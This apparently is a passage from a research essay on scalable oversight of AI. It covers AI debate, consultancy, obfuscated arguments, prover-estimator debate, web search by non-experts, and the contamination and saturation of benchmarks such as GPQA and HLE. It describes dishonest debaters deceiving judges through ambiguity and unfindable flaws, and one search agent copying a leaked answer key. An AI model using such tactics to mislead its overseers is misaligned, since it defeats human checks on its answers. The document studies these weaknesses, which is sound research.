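There is a good argument that written questions cannot test tacit knowledge. Whoever writes a science question can normally also explain in writing why the answer is right. The solution to the puck question fits in a paragraph, and a reader who has that paragraph needs no feel for collisions. Also, if the strong interactional hypothesis is true, people who had only talked to practitioners could do as well as practitioners on any written test, so the test could not show who can do the work. Someone might answer every question about a cell-culture protocol and still contaminate the cells. Finding out whether novices can carry out such a protocol requires laboratory trials.

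There is also a good argument for the opposite answer, that a written test can depend on tacit knowledge. A woman asked which of four photographs shows her brother is answering a multiple-choice question, but she relies on an ability she can't explain. A written science question may work the same way. If it describes a failed reaction and asks which of four causes is most likely, a chemist who has seen hundreds of reactions fail might pick the right one long before finding a reason. Even the idea of interactional expertise supports this view to some extent. Collins and Evans insist that fluency in a field's language itself involves a great deal of tacit knowledge, so a test in language alone can still expose people who lack it.

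The two arguments concern different skills. A written question cannot test a steady hand, but it can require judgement about what kind of problem this is or which approximation is safe. If tacit skill explains some of the failures on GPQA, it must be this kind of judgement. A written solution does not rule this out, because it records the steps the expert took and omits the wrong approaches the expert never considered. Showing those steps to a non-expert therefore removes the need for both judgement and reasoning, and a researcher who runs only that experiment will attribute the whole gain to reasoning.

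## Why the kind of gap matters for oversight methods

The judge of a debate has to settle the last disputed point alone, however well the two debaters argue. Both the nature of that point and the judge's chance of getting it right depend on what the judge lacks.

The cell biologist who tried the puck question could judge a debate about it between two AIs, one defending the correct answer, 6.0 J, and the other a wrong one.

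### What remains for the judge to settle

If the wrong answer is 9.6 J, she may not know that a free rod spins when something hits its end. The honest debater can quote a textbook passage about this, and she only has to trust the quotation. In the hidden-text experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a software tool confirms that a quoted passage really is in the text. Debate needs some guarantee of this kind. Irving and colleagues point out that two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting the debaters choose which pixels to reveal, without being able to fake them, raised the judge's accuracy from 59% with random pixels to 89%.

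The dishonest debater could mislead by quoting, word for word, the formula for a rod hit in the middle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that an overseer may verify the right proposition and still adopt an interpretation that the AI chose strategically. The honest debater would have to explain why the formula doesn't apply here, and the dispute would no longer be about a fact.

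Now suppose the biologist knows all the facts, and the wrong answer is 4.5 J. The dishonest debater got it by calculating the spin about the middle of the rod. The biologist may not be able to follow the whole calculation, but the honest debater can ask her to check where the rod balances with the puck attached. She can see that it won't balance at its middle with a weight stuck to one end.

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers to show how far this narrowing can go. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

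A judge may be able to check a step without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, where someone who has never heard of a "forgetful functor" can still see that the conclusion follows from what both debaters accept. They expect this example to make readers uneasy, and a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, described in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, gives some reason for unease. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and their combined verdict was unreliable.

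A question about why a chemical reaction failed could be harder still. One debater blames wet solvent and the other an old catalyst, each relying on intuition from seeing very many such failures. They may have no passage to quote and no smaller step for a judge to check. A patient might choose between two doctors by their track records, but debaters are usually copies of the same model and have the same record. Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons to worry, noting that people routinely reason with concepts they can't formalise and that "it is challenging to have debates about these questions".

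A judge can sometimes still check an answer that an expert reached through tacit skill. The physicist's intuition about the puck and the rod leads to the same answer as the algebra, which a judge can check. Debate can therefore work if an explicit argument can replace the expert's intuition and is short enough to use.

### A toy model

A simple model shows how much depends on that last step. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a debate narrows the dispute to one step, which the judge can settle with probability *q*. Otherwise the judge guesses. The judge's accuracy is then

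*q* + (1 − *q*) / 2 = (1 + *q*) / 2

Compare this with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. The adviser's argument has ten steps, and a wrong argument has a flaw in exactly one of them. The judge has time to check three steps and accepts the answer unless a flaw turns up. When the adviser is right, the judge accepts and is right too. When the adviser is wrong, the judge picks the flawed step with probability 0.3 and recognises the flaw with probability *q*. Accuracy is then

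0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3*q* = 0.5 + 0.15*q*

| What the judge mainly lacks | *q* | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.635 |
| Reasoning | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Tacit skill | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Debate is better by 0.35*q*, so it has no advantage if the judge can never settle the disputed step. A judge with time to check all ten of the adviser's steps would score 0.5 + 0.5*q*, the same as in the debate. In this model, the opposing debater spares the judge a search but doesn't make any step easier to judge.

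The assumption about guessing is optimistic, because a dishonest debater who sounds convincing might win more than half of the disputes that the judge can't settle. If such a debater won 70% of them, a judge with *q* = 0.6 would be right 72% of the time instead of 80%. A judge with *q* = 0 would be right only 30% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The model also assumes that the judge never rejects a sound step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* warns that each additional check is another chance to reject a true claim. A judge with *q* = 0.9 who wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps would score 77%, not 95%, after checking all ten of the adviser's steps. This favours debate, where the judge checks only one step.

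The figure of 0.3 holds only if the judge picks steps at random. It could be smaller if an adviser steers the conversation towards sound steps, and it would be larger if the argument had several flaws. The value of *q* may also differ between one debater and two. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that some AI judges verified far less once a critic joined, and that debate then gave them no measurable benefit.

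The most important assumption, however, is that the honest debater can find the flawed step.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A team at OpenAI ran into this problem after testing debate with people in every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* (2020) that they tried questions about a text the judge could not see, but settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, partly because these require concepts that confuse the judges. One problem is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

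One team testing debate as an oversight method didn't expect it to cover everything that people know. The team had trouble with a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed what happens but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could explain why. It decided to avoid questions where a debater's only argument is that experience shows the answer. Avoiding them arguably excludes much of what an experienced practitioner knows.

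In the early debates, dishonest debaters often dodged questions and changed the subject. The team therefore made both sides break their arguments into a few short claims and spend the next round on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In a version of the ice problem, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, and a debater could switch meanings depending on which claim was under attack. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know what has happened since. The opponent must then stick to one meaning or risk an open contradiction.

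Barnes found a harder problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances must be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. When she answered for the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

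Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called such cases obfuscated arguments. The argument is long and has only a few flawed steps, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the judge can't easily tell the flawed argument from the correct one.

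Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its prime factors. A dishonest debater can pick some number *X* and claim that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this particular example would defeat debate, because the judge might learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime.

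A debater defending a wrong answer can look for a claim that sounds reasonable, would support that answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater has a large tree of claims with an error somewhere in it, and knows no better than the opponent where the error is. This method appeared to work for all the physics questions being studied.

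In the toy model, this more than cancels the benefit of debate. Suppose the debate depends on the dishonest debater's ten steps, and the honest debater challenges one at random. The step is sound with probability 0.9, in which case a judge who can settle it will side with the wrong debater. Accuracy becomes 0.5 − 0.4*q*, so it falls as the judge gets better at checking steps, reaching 0.14 at *q* = 0.9. A judge could refuse to trust long arguments, but then honest debaters would lose whenever the truth takes long to explain.

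Honest arguments in a debate are often long because honest debaters can't use their own shortcuts. An expert may know a concept that would shorten the argument and trust it from experience, but in a debate they must either justify that trust to the judge or argue without the concept. One of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano show has around 30 claims, with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. Even that confidence may not be enough, because if 30 claims must all be true and each independently has a 1% chance of being false, the whole argument has only a 74% chance of holding up.

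A gap in tacit skill can be a practical obstacle to oversight. Barnes and Christiano conclude that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of many answers without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an equally strong argument that a layperson could check. In a comment on their post, Barnes gives the example of an expert who might want to tell the judge that they have done many physics problems and that one approach feels messy while another feels clean. She doubts that debate works well for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

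The evidence is thin because it comes from a small set of physics problems. When asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes said the team had not tested this systematically, but she suspected that AI models might be better than people at constructing such arguments.

### Putting odds on the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical reply in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each one. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. This continues until a person can judge the claim directly. Apart from an initial reward for agreeing with the estimator's first estimate, the prover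 gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither AI can locate it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error is at most one percentage point. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is therefore gains almost nothing by hiding it, and the estimator needs only modestly more computing effort than the prover.

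The drawback is that an honest prover can also lose. The estimator might cast a little doubt on every subclaim, which is enough to defeat some arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. By the same definition, a chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%. The puck calculation is a chain of this kind, so each extra step makes it less stable.

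If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, that answer loses along with the false ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, because the method gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that proof-checking software might handle mathematical claims, and their method could then be kept for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

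Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Its first published version had an error in the main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and fixed. More importantly, the theory assumes that human judgement of the final claim is correct. It helps a debater who can't find the flaw, but not a judge who lacks the tacit skill to evaluate that claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify systematic errors in human judgement as a problem for future work.

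### Should an experiment mix the gaps?

Researchers who test these methods must decide what to withhold from the judge. In 2018, when AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge can't see. The debaters' extra knowledge then stands in for better thinking. Michael and colleagues hid a story from their judges, and they call their experiments only a proxy for supervising AI with broadly greater capabilities.

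Kenton and colleagues favor a mixed gap because overseers will face this broader superiority, and they use strong AI models as debaters and weaker ones as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, defend a similar choice because it includes abilities such as persuasion, although they admit that benchmark scores are a limited measure of the gap. Abilities may also interact. Persuasive skill matters most when the judge can't settle the disputed step, so an experiment that tests persuasion and missing expertise separately could miss the danger of the two combined.

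The case against a mixed gap is that it doesn't show which shortfall the method made up for. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time after a debate. In the toy model, they could reach that score with *q* = 0.6 on every question. They could also reach it by settling every dispute about facts, which make up 60% of the questions, and guessing whenever a dispute is about judgement. The overall score would be the same in both cases, but if future disputes were all about judgement, judges in the first case would still score 80%, while those in the second would drop to 50%.

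A result in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the same ambiguity. The paper tests a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, the method helped the weakest AI judges but slightly harmed the stronger ones. The proposed explanation is that stronger judges can reason through a debate on their own. But weaker models usually also know less, so the advisers may have helped them by supplying facts.

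Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, note how hard it is to adjust for the amount of "information" or "intelligence" that a method delivers to the judge. In their experiment, they gave a calculator to some debaters but not to the judge, a difference that researchers can add or remove at will. Researchers can also weaken mainly the judge's reasoning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a test in which the judge model could not reason in writing before its verdict and had fewer than fifty words for its reply.

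The kind of gap also affects which baseline is fair. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues compare debate with the judge's unaided accuracy when the debaters are more capable, but with consultancy when the debaters have a text that the judge can't see. In the second case, a judge with neither the text nor any help would be too easy to beat.

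A mixed gap, in both knowledge and reasoning, is not necessarily realistic either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a weaker model acting as judge may reason too poorly to follow a debate, or that its weaknesses may differ from those of a person facing superhuman AI. Hiding information from the judge at least leaves its reasoning intact.

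The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of judges. Carro and colleagues chose simple questions about unfamiliar subjects, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. About half of the judges start with the right general belief, so the experiment can show whether debate talks them out of it. But a search engine could settle many of these questions, so the debaters' better reasoning may have made little difference.

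For now, experiments with a single gap are more useful, because the mix of what overseers lack will change as AI improves, and a result for one mix is weak evidence about another. Researchers still need experiments that combine gaps to detect how the gaps interact. Ideally, they would use the same questions for both.

Kenton and colleagues came close to distinguishing missing facts from missing reasoning in a test with GPQA questions. In one version, the judge and the debaters saw only the question. In the other, the debaters also had an article that explained the answer. The questions were equally hard in both versions, but such an article contains both facts and reasoning. To separate the two, researchers would also need a version in which the judge has the article's facts and only the debaters have its explanation.

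## What web search gives non-experts and how the questions have aged

A search engine can supply facts and sometimes whole solutions, but only in response to the words someone types. Two sample questions in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page of test results for AI models, show how much the choice of words matters.

One question names four proteins that work in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, and asks which one's mutations a father is least likely to pass on. Children inherit their mitochondria almost entirely from their mothers, so the answer is the protein whose gene is in mitochondrial DNA. A physicist who realises this can look up each protein. In the other question, a chemist leaving the laboratory complains that some compounds are "on top of each other". Chemists say this about compounds with such similar polarities that chromatography hardly separates them. Any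 chemist could explain this in a sentence, but an outsider has little to search for except the phrase itself, which has many uses outside chemistry.

The non-expert may lack only facts in both cases, but a search engine is much more likely to supply them in the first case. People who fail to answer a question with web search may therefore still lack only facts that a short note from an expert would supply.

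### What experts type

*How Medical Expertise Influences Web Search Interaction*, a 2008 study of search logs, found that medical experts and non-experts differed in the vocabulary of their queries, the sites they visited and the way they searched. In *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, White, Dumais and Teevan (2009) compared the two groups on a larger scale and over a longer period, in medicine, finance, law and computer science. They cite earlier research suggesting that experts are also more successful at finding what they want.

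Search logs can't show how much of experts' success comes from better queries, because experts also know which sites to trust and understand more of what they read there. White and colleagues inferred who was an expert from visits to a few hand-picked websites, which guaranteed some of the difference in browsing between experts and non-experts.

A more direct test would give outsiders an expert's queries but not the pages the expert opened. If the cell biologist searched for "angular momentum collision free rod" and then solved the puck question, she would have lacked only the right search terms. If she still chose the formula for a rod hit in the middle, she would also need help using the pages she found.

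### When a search supports the wrong answer

Searching can also make people more confident in something false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict was the reference.

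In the first experiment, 3,006 people received three articles each within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a random group to search online before rating them. This encouragement raised the chance that someone would rate a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30%.

In the second experiment, 1,010 people judged one such article, then searched online and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called the article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false or misleading.

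The results for true articles change how to interpret these numbers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of ratings that called an article true.

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As in 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
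| 4 | As in 2, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching seems to have made people more likely to believe the articles they checked, whether true or false. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose a little more than belief in false ones, so searchers became slightly better at telling them apart. In the other three, belief in false articles rose more.

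The fifth experiment suggests that unreliable search results could be a reason for this. A browser extension recorded the first ten Google results that each searcher saw. Searchers who saw a substantial share of unreliable news sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who did not search, while searchers who saw only very reliable sites were not. This doesn't prove that the results caused the beliefs, because people's queries helped determine what they saw.

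When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, and searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did.

Search doesn't always reinforce an error. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the internet. In any case, the people who tried GPQA were more skilled than a typical survey participant and had far more time.

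Taking search terms from a Google-proof question can still mislead a non-expert, even on a topic like collisions, where propaganda doesn't flood the web. The biologist based her search on the words "kinetic energy" in the question and found an accurate page that confirmed her mistake.

### Failing to find and failing to use

OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, tests search much more directly than GPQA. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until nothing else satisfied them all. They checked that a few simple searches did not reveal the answer, and made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. The questions are hard enough that *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later set of the same kind, used ten of them to screen its own question writers. Candidates could use only web search and had to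 spend at least two hours before giving up, but they needed only two correct answers to pass.

A question of this type might ask for a footballer who was born in a port, studied law and scored in exactly two cup finals. Finding him could take all day, but anyone given his name can check the three conditions. This resembles a problem in NP in the complexity analogy from *AI safety via debate*, where a right answer comes with a short proof. The puck question is different, because telling the biologist that the answer is 6.0 J doesn't help her confirm it.

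Even BrowseComp answers are not always easy to check. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave annotators 1,005 questions with their answers and supporting pages that an AI model had found. The annotators could search for more evidence, but only 830 questions passed. They usually rejected a question because they could not find support for every part of it with reasonable effort.

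Chen and colleagues then built a fixed library of 100,195 documents and had AI agents, models that can search repeatedly on their own, answer the 830 questions from it. Because the researchers knew which documents supported each answer, they could measure what an agent found separately from whether it answered correctly. They also ran the agents with either a traditional keyword search engine or a newer one that matches documents by meaning.

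| Agent | Supporting documents found, keyword engine | Correct answers, keyword engine | Supporting documents found, newer engine | Correct answers, newer engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 15% | 37% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23% | 16% | 51% | 36% |
| o3 | 57% | 49% | 73% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 56% | 79% | 70% |

The newer engine improved every agent's accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points, but sharing an engine did not give agents the same access to the facts. With the newer engine, GPT-5 found more than twice as many of the supporting documents as GPT-4.1. It also made about 22 searches per question, compared with nine for GPT-4.1, so the extra searches may explain part of the difference.

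Claude Opus 4 found considerably more of the evidence than GPT-4.1 but answered hardly any more questions correctly. It seems to have failed to use what it found, although the documents the two models found may not have been equally useful.

*LiveBrowseComp* examines this failure more closely. It counts a supporting document as used if its evidence appears in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. None of the four models tested used more than a third of the supporting documents. More than half of the agents' queries came from the models' own ideas rather than from anything they had retrieved.

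The researchers also removed every supporting document from the library, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. Without search, six models had solved an average of 26% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. When they could search this library, the average fell to 6%. The agents mostly failed to keep correct hunches when their searches turned up nothing useful.

Researchers could separate these failures in people by giving non-experts GPQA questions and a fixed library in which experts had marked the useful pages. Non-experts who never opened those pages would have failed to find the facts, while those who read them and still answered wrongly would need the steps or more practice.

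### Answers leak onto the web

The label "Google-proof" describes how well a particular group of people answered a question using the web as it existed at the time. A question can lose the label if, for example, someone posts its answer online.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on GPQA, on the factual questions of SimpleQA, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. They checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the question with its answer from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents did so for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions, depending on the agent. In one case, an agent compared its answer with the posted one and switched to it.

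The HLE questions whose answers leaked might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on the affected questions across the benchmarks fell by about 15%. The leaks still had little effect on overall scores because they were rare, and agents from other companies almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face.

The leaks mattered especially little on GPQA. The Perplexity agents scored about the same with full web access, no web access, or searches limited to pages from before the questions were published. On HLE, by contrast, web access roughly tripled one agent's score. By mid-2025, these models could apparently answer most GPQA questions without the web. That doesn't tell us what people needed, since the models had already been trained on a great deal of science.

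Hugging Face is only one place where answers can appear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six medical question sets and distinguished three kinds of leak:

- The search results point to the benchmark itself, for example through its name in a web address.
- A page contains the wording or source of the question but not the answer.
- A page contains both the question and the answer.

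Only the last kind consistently helped. On MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, the main agent had the right answer 19% of the time just before such a page appeared and 79% just after. The agent could find answers to nearly a quarter of that set. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% across the six sets, which did not include GPQA.

A high leakage rate doesn't always raise scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical set. But it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so it had little room to improve. A person who doesn't know the answer has much more to gain from the same page, and novices in one later trial found benchmark answers online.

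### The search page now answers

In 2023, a search usually returned a list of pages that the non-expert had to choose from and understand. Since 2024, Google has shown AI-written answers above the ordinary results for many searches. Someone who pastes in a multiple-choice science question today may therefore get an answer and an explanation without opening a page.

If the AI answer is right on 90% of the questions and a non-expert always copies it, the non-expert also scores 90%, or 0.87 after correcting for chance, well above GPQA's experts. But this person could not confirm any of the answers and would accept all of the AI's mistakes, so a rise from 34% to 90% would not mean that non-experts had become better overseers.

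Anyone who repeats the original experiment now has to decide what web search includes. One group could search without AI answers, and another could use the web as it is. A third could see the AI answers but have no web access, which would show how many of the AI's mistakes people catch without searching. Blocking AI answers doesn't restore the web of 2023, because people have since posted discussions and copies of the questions. Han and colleagues used a date filter to exclude newer pages, but such filters can miss undated pages.

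### Close to the ceiling

The AI models behind such answers now score far higher on GPQA than the experts used as its human baseline. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% as of October 2026, while experts scored between 70% and 81% on the same questions.

Much cheaper models are also ahead. In Vals AI's final ranking, from September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4% and took about 20 seconds per question. Qwen 3.8 27B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, scored 88.9%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer show meaningful differences between them.

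Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, dates this saturation to the winter of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he argues that two years was an impressively long time for a test written before today's reasoning models to last. He attributes its longevity partly to the cost and effort of having experts try one another's questions.

Some of the questions that models still "miss" may have wrong answers in the answer key. On the full set, experts disagreed with the question writers about a quarter of the time, even after discounting mistakes the experts acknowledged. Diamond should have far fewer errors, but a faulty question can still get in if the expert checkers make the same mistake as its writer.

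*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used models' answers to look for suspect questions and flagged 6 of 165 from Diamond, or 3.6%. On these questions, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models chose the same option, which the key marks as wrong. The key could be wrong, or the strong models could equally have picked a very convincing wrong option, since the question writers chose wrong options that would look plausible.

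If all six answer keys were wrong, someone who understood the science perfectly would score about 96%, close to GPT-6 Astra's result. Nobody has shown that the model misses those six questions. But once a model's score reaches the share of questions with correct keys, it can improve only by predicting the question writers' mistakes.

### When the experts are no longer on top

On GPQA, the best models now outscore experts as well as non-experts, so they no longer fit into the gap that sandwiching needs.

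Disagreement with an expert is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake. If a model is right on 96% of Diamond questions, an expert on 70%, and their errors are independent, the model will be right and the expert wrong on about 29% of questions, while the reverse will happen on about 3%. An experiment that treated the expert's verdict as the truth would mark down non-experts mostly for accepting correct answers. Real errors probably cluster on the hardest questions, which would make the ratio less extreme than ten to one.

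Researchers can avoid this by grading against the answer key, but then the non-experts have few mistakes to catch. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, so it misses about seven of the 198 Diamond questions, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those. A non-expert who trusted the model blindly would do better than nearly every expert, so a high score would be poor evidence that any method of oversight had worked.

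One remedy is to use an older model. GPT-4o scored about 54% on Vals AI's test and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 59%, both between the scores of the two human groups. But an older model may make cruder mistakes than the systems people will need to supervise, and a method that exposes crude mistakes may not work on subtler ones.

Another option is to make a strong model defend a wrong answer, as debate and consultancy do. This supplies as many wrong arguments as an experiment needs, and here the model's greater ability makes the test more realistic. The answer key provides knowledge that no one will have when overseeing such systems outside experiments. However, a model told to defend a wrong answer may argue differently from one that gives a wrong answer by mistake.

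### Do harder questions restore the gap?

HLE was one response to the saturation of earlier tests. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions. HLE's makers wanted questions that a quick internet search could not answer. Scale AI, which built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, used AI search models to flag questions that might be searchable. People then checked the flagged questions by hand and removed those with easily found answers.

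This procedure checks whether answers are already on the web, while GPQA's non-experts could also combine what they found to work out an answer. One Perplexity agent scored much higher on HLE with web access, which suggests that much of the help it needed was still online, though some of it came from pages published after the questions.

Low scores on such tests may also be due more to faulty questions than to weak models. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions from six physics sets. Removing the questions they judged faulty raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE's text-only physics questions from 47.3% to 78.7%.

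The score rose because the reviewers cut the set from 202 questions to 116. The average number of correct answers fell from about 95 to 91. For this set, they reviewed only questions that the model had failed every time in a separate run, so a question with a wrong answer key would have stayed in if the model's answer happened to match the key. The selection therefore favours the model, much as GPQA Diamond's selection favours the experts who chose its questions.

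Ansari and colleagues have stronger evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of questions on the physics of solids and liquids. The reviewers kept 49 of the 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs, and the same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the model's official score was 32.3%. When the reviewers graded it against solutions they had derived themselves, it scored 82.6% on 56 of the 70 problems with their original wording. So faulty questions and grading largely explain the gap that these sets seemed to show between models and experts.

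Experts also dispute some of HLE's answers in other subjects. Its makers had experts review a selection of the biology, chemistry and health questions and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%. Even if every answer were corrected, using HLE for sandwiching would also require scores from two groups of people. Specialists would have to beat the model on questions in their own field, and capable people from other fields would have to do worse than the model even with time and web search. HLE covers more than 100 subjects, so collecting those scores would take many specialists.

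Questions about recent facts can restore a different gap, between what a model already knows and what it has to find. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Without searching, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, scores were 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort on both sets. These questions are useful for testing whether an agent can find new information, but less useful for testing oversight, because an overseer who has the answer can usually check it on the web.

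In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham argues that new tests must give up at least one familiar feature: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading or the superiority of human experts. Several of his examples would not help with oversight. Top models scored around 40% at matching furniture parts to steps in an instruction manual, but ordinary people seem able to do this, so the overseer would know more than the model. Unsolved mathematical problems do not need a better human expert if a program can check the solution, but then the overseer has little left to judge.

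Work that is hard to grade comes closer to the real oversight problem. Epoch AI suggests putting AI work through the same review as human work, for example by submitting papers to conferences and law journals. An oversight experiment could ask non-experts to predict the specialist reviewers' decisions with a model's help. Specialists also disagree about such work, so the experiment would need several reviews of each piece to find the highest accuracy a non-expert could reach.

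## Experiments that supply AI models with the missing facts

Researchers can run the intervention test much more easily on AI models than on people, because a model keeps no memory of its last attempt, so researchers can give it the same question again with different help. Li and colleagues did this with GPQA and two other question sets, using a method they call KRUX, which gives models facts from a stronger model's reasoning. They also trained some of the models to reason at greater length, so their results show how much the facts help with and without better reasoning.

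### From a solution to a list of facts

In KRUX, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, writes out its reasoning about a question. It then lists every piece of knowledge in that reasoning, such as a definition or a mechanism. Each item must be a general sentence that makes sense without the question. A weaker model receives the list, followed by the question. Because the order of the facts can affect a model's answer, the researchers average the results of five runs, each with the list in a different random order.

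The weaker models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both far smaller than DeepSeek-R1. For the reasoning training, copies of each learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions to about 460,000 competition mathematics problems and 510,000 science questions.

### Facts and reasoning training compared

Qwen's results on GPQA fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Without supplied facts | With supplied facts | Gain from facts |
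|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 35.27% | 47.19% | 11.9 points |
| With reasoning training | 40.81% | 54.46% | 13.7 points |
| Gain from training | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | |

The order of the two kinds of help, facts and training, makes only a modest difference here. Facts close 40% of the gap to the GPQA experts' 65% score when they come first and 46% when they come second. Training closes 19% when first and 24% when second. With both, 35% of the gap remains.

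Llama started lower, at 28.13%, and reached 43.57% with facts, 39.43% with training and 54.73% with both. Facts added about 15 points with or without training, and training added about 11 points with or without facts. Llama showed no extra gain from combining the two. Qwen's small extra gain may have been noise, since scores with facts typically varied by one or two points between runs.

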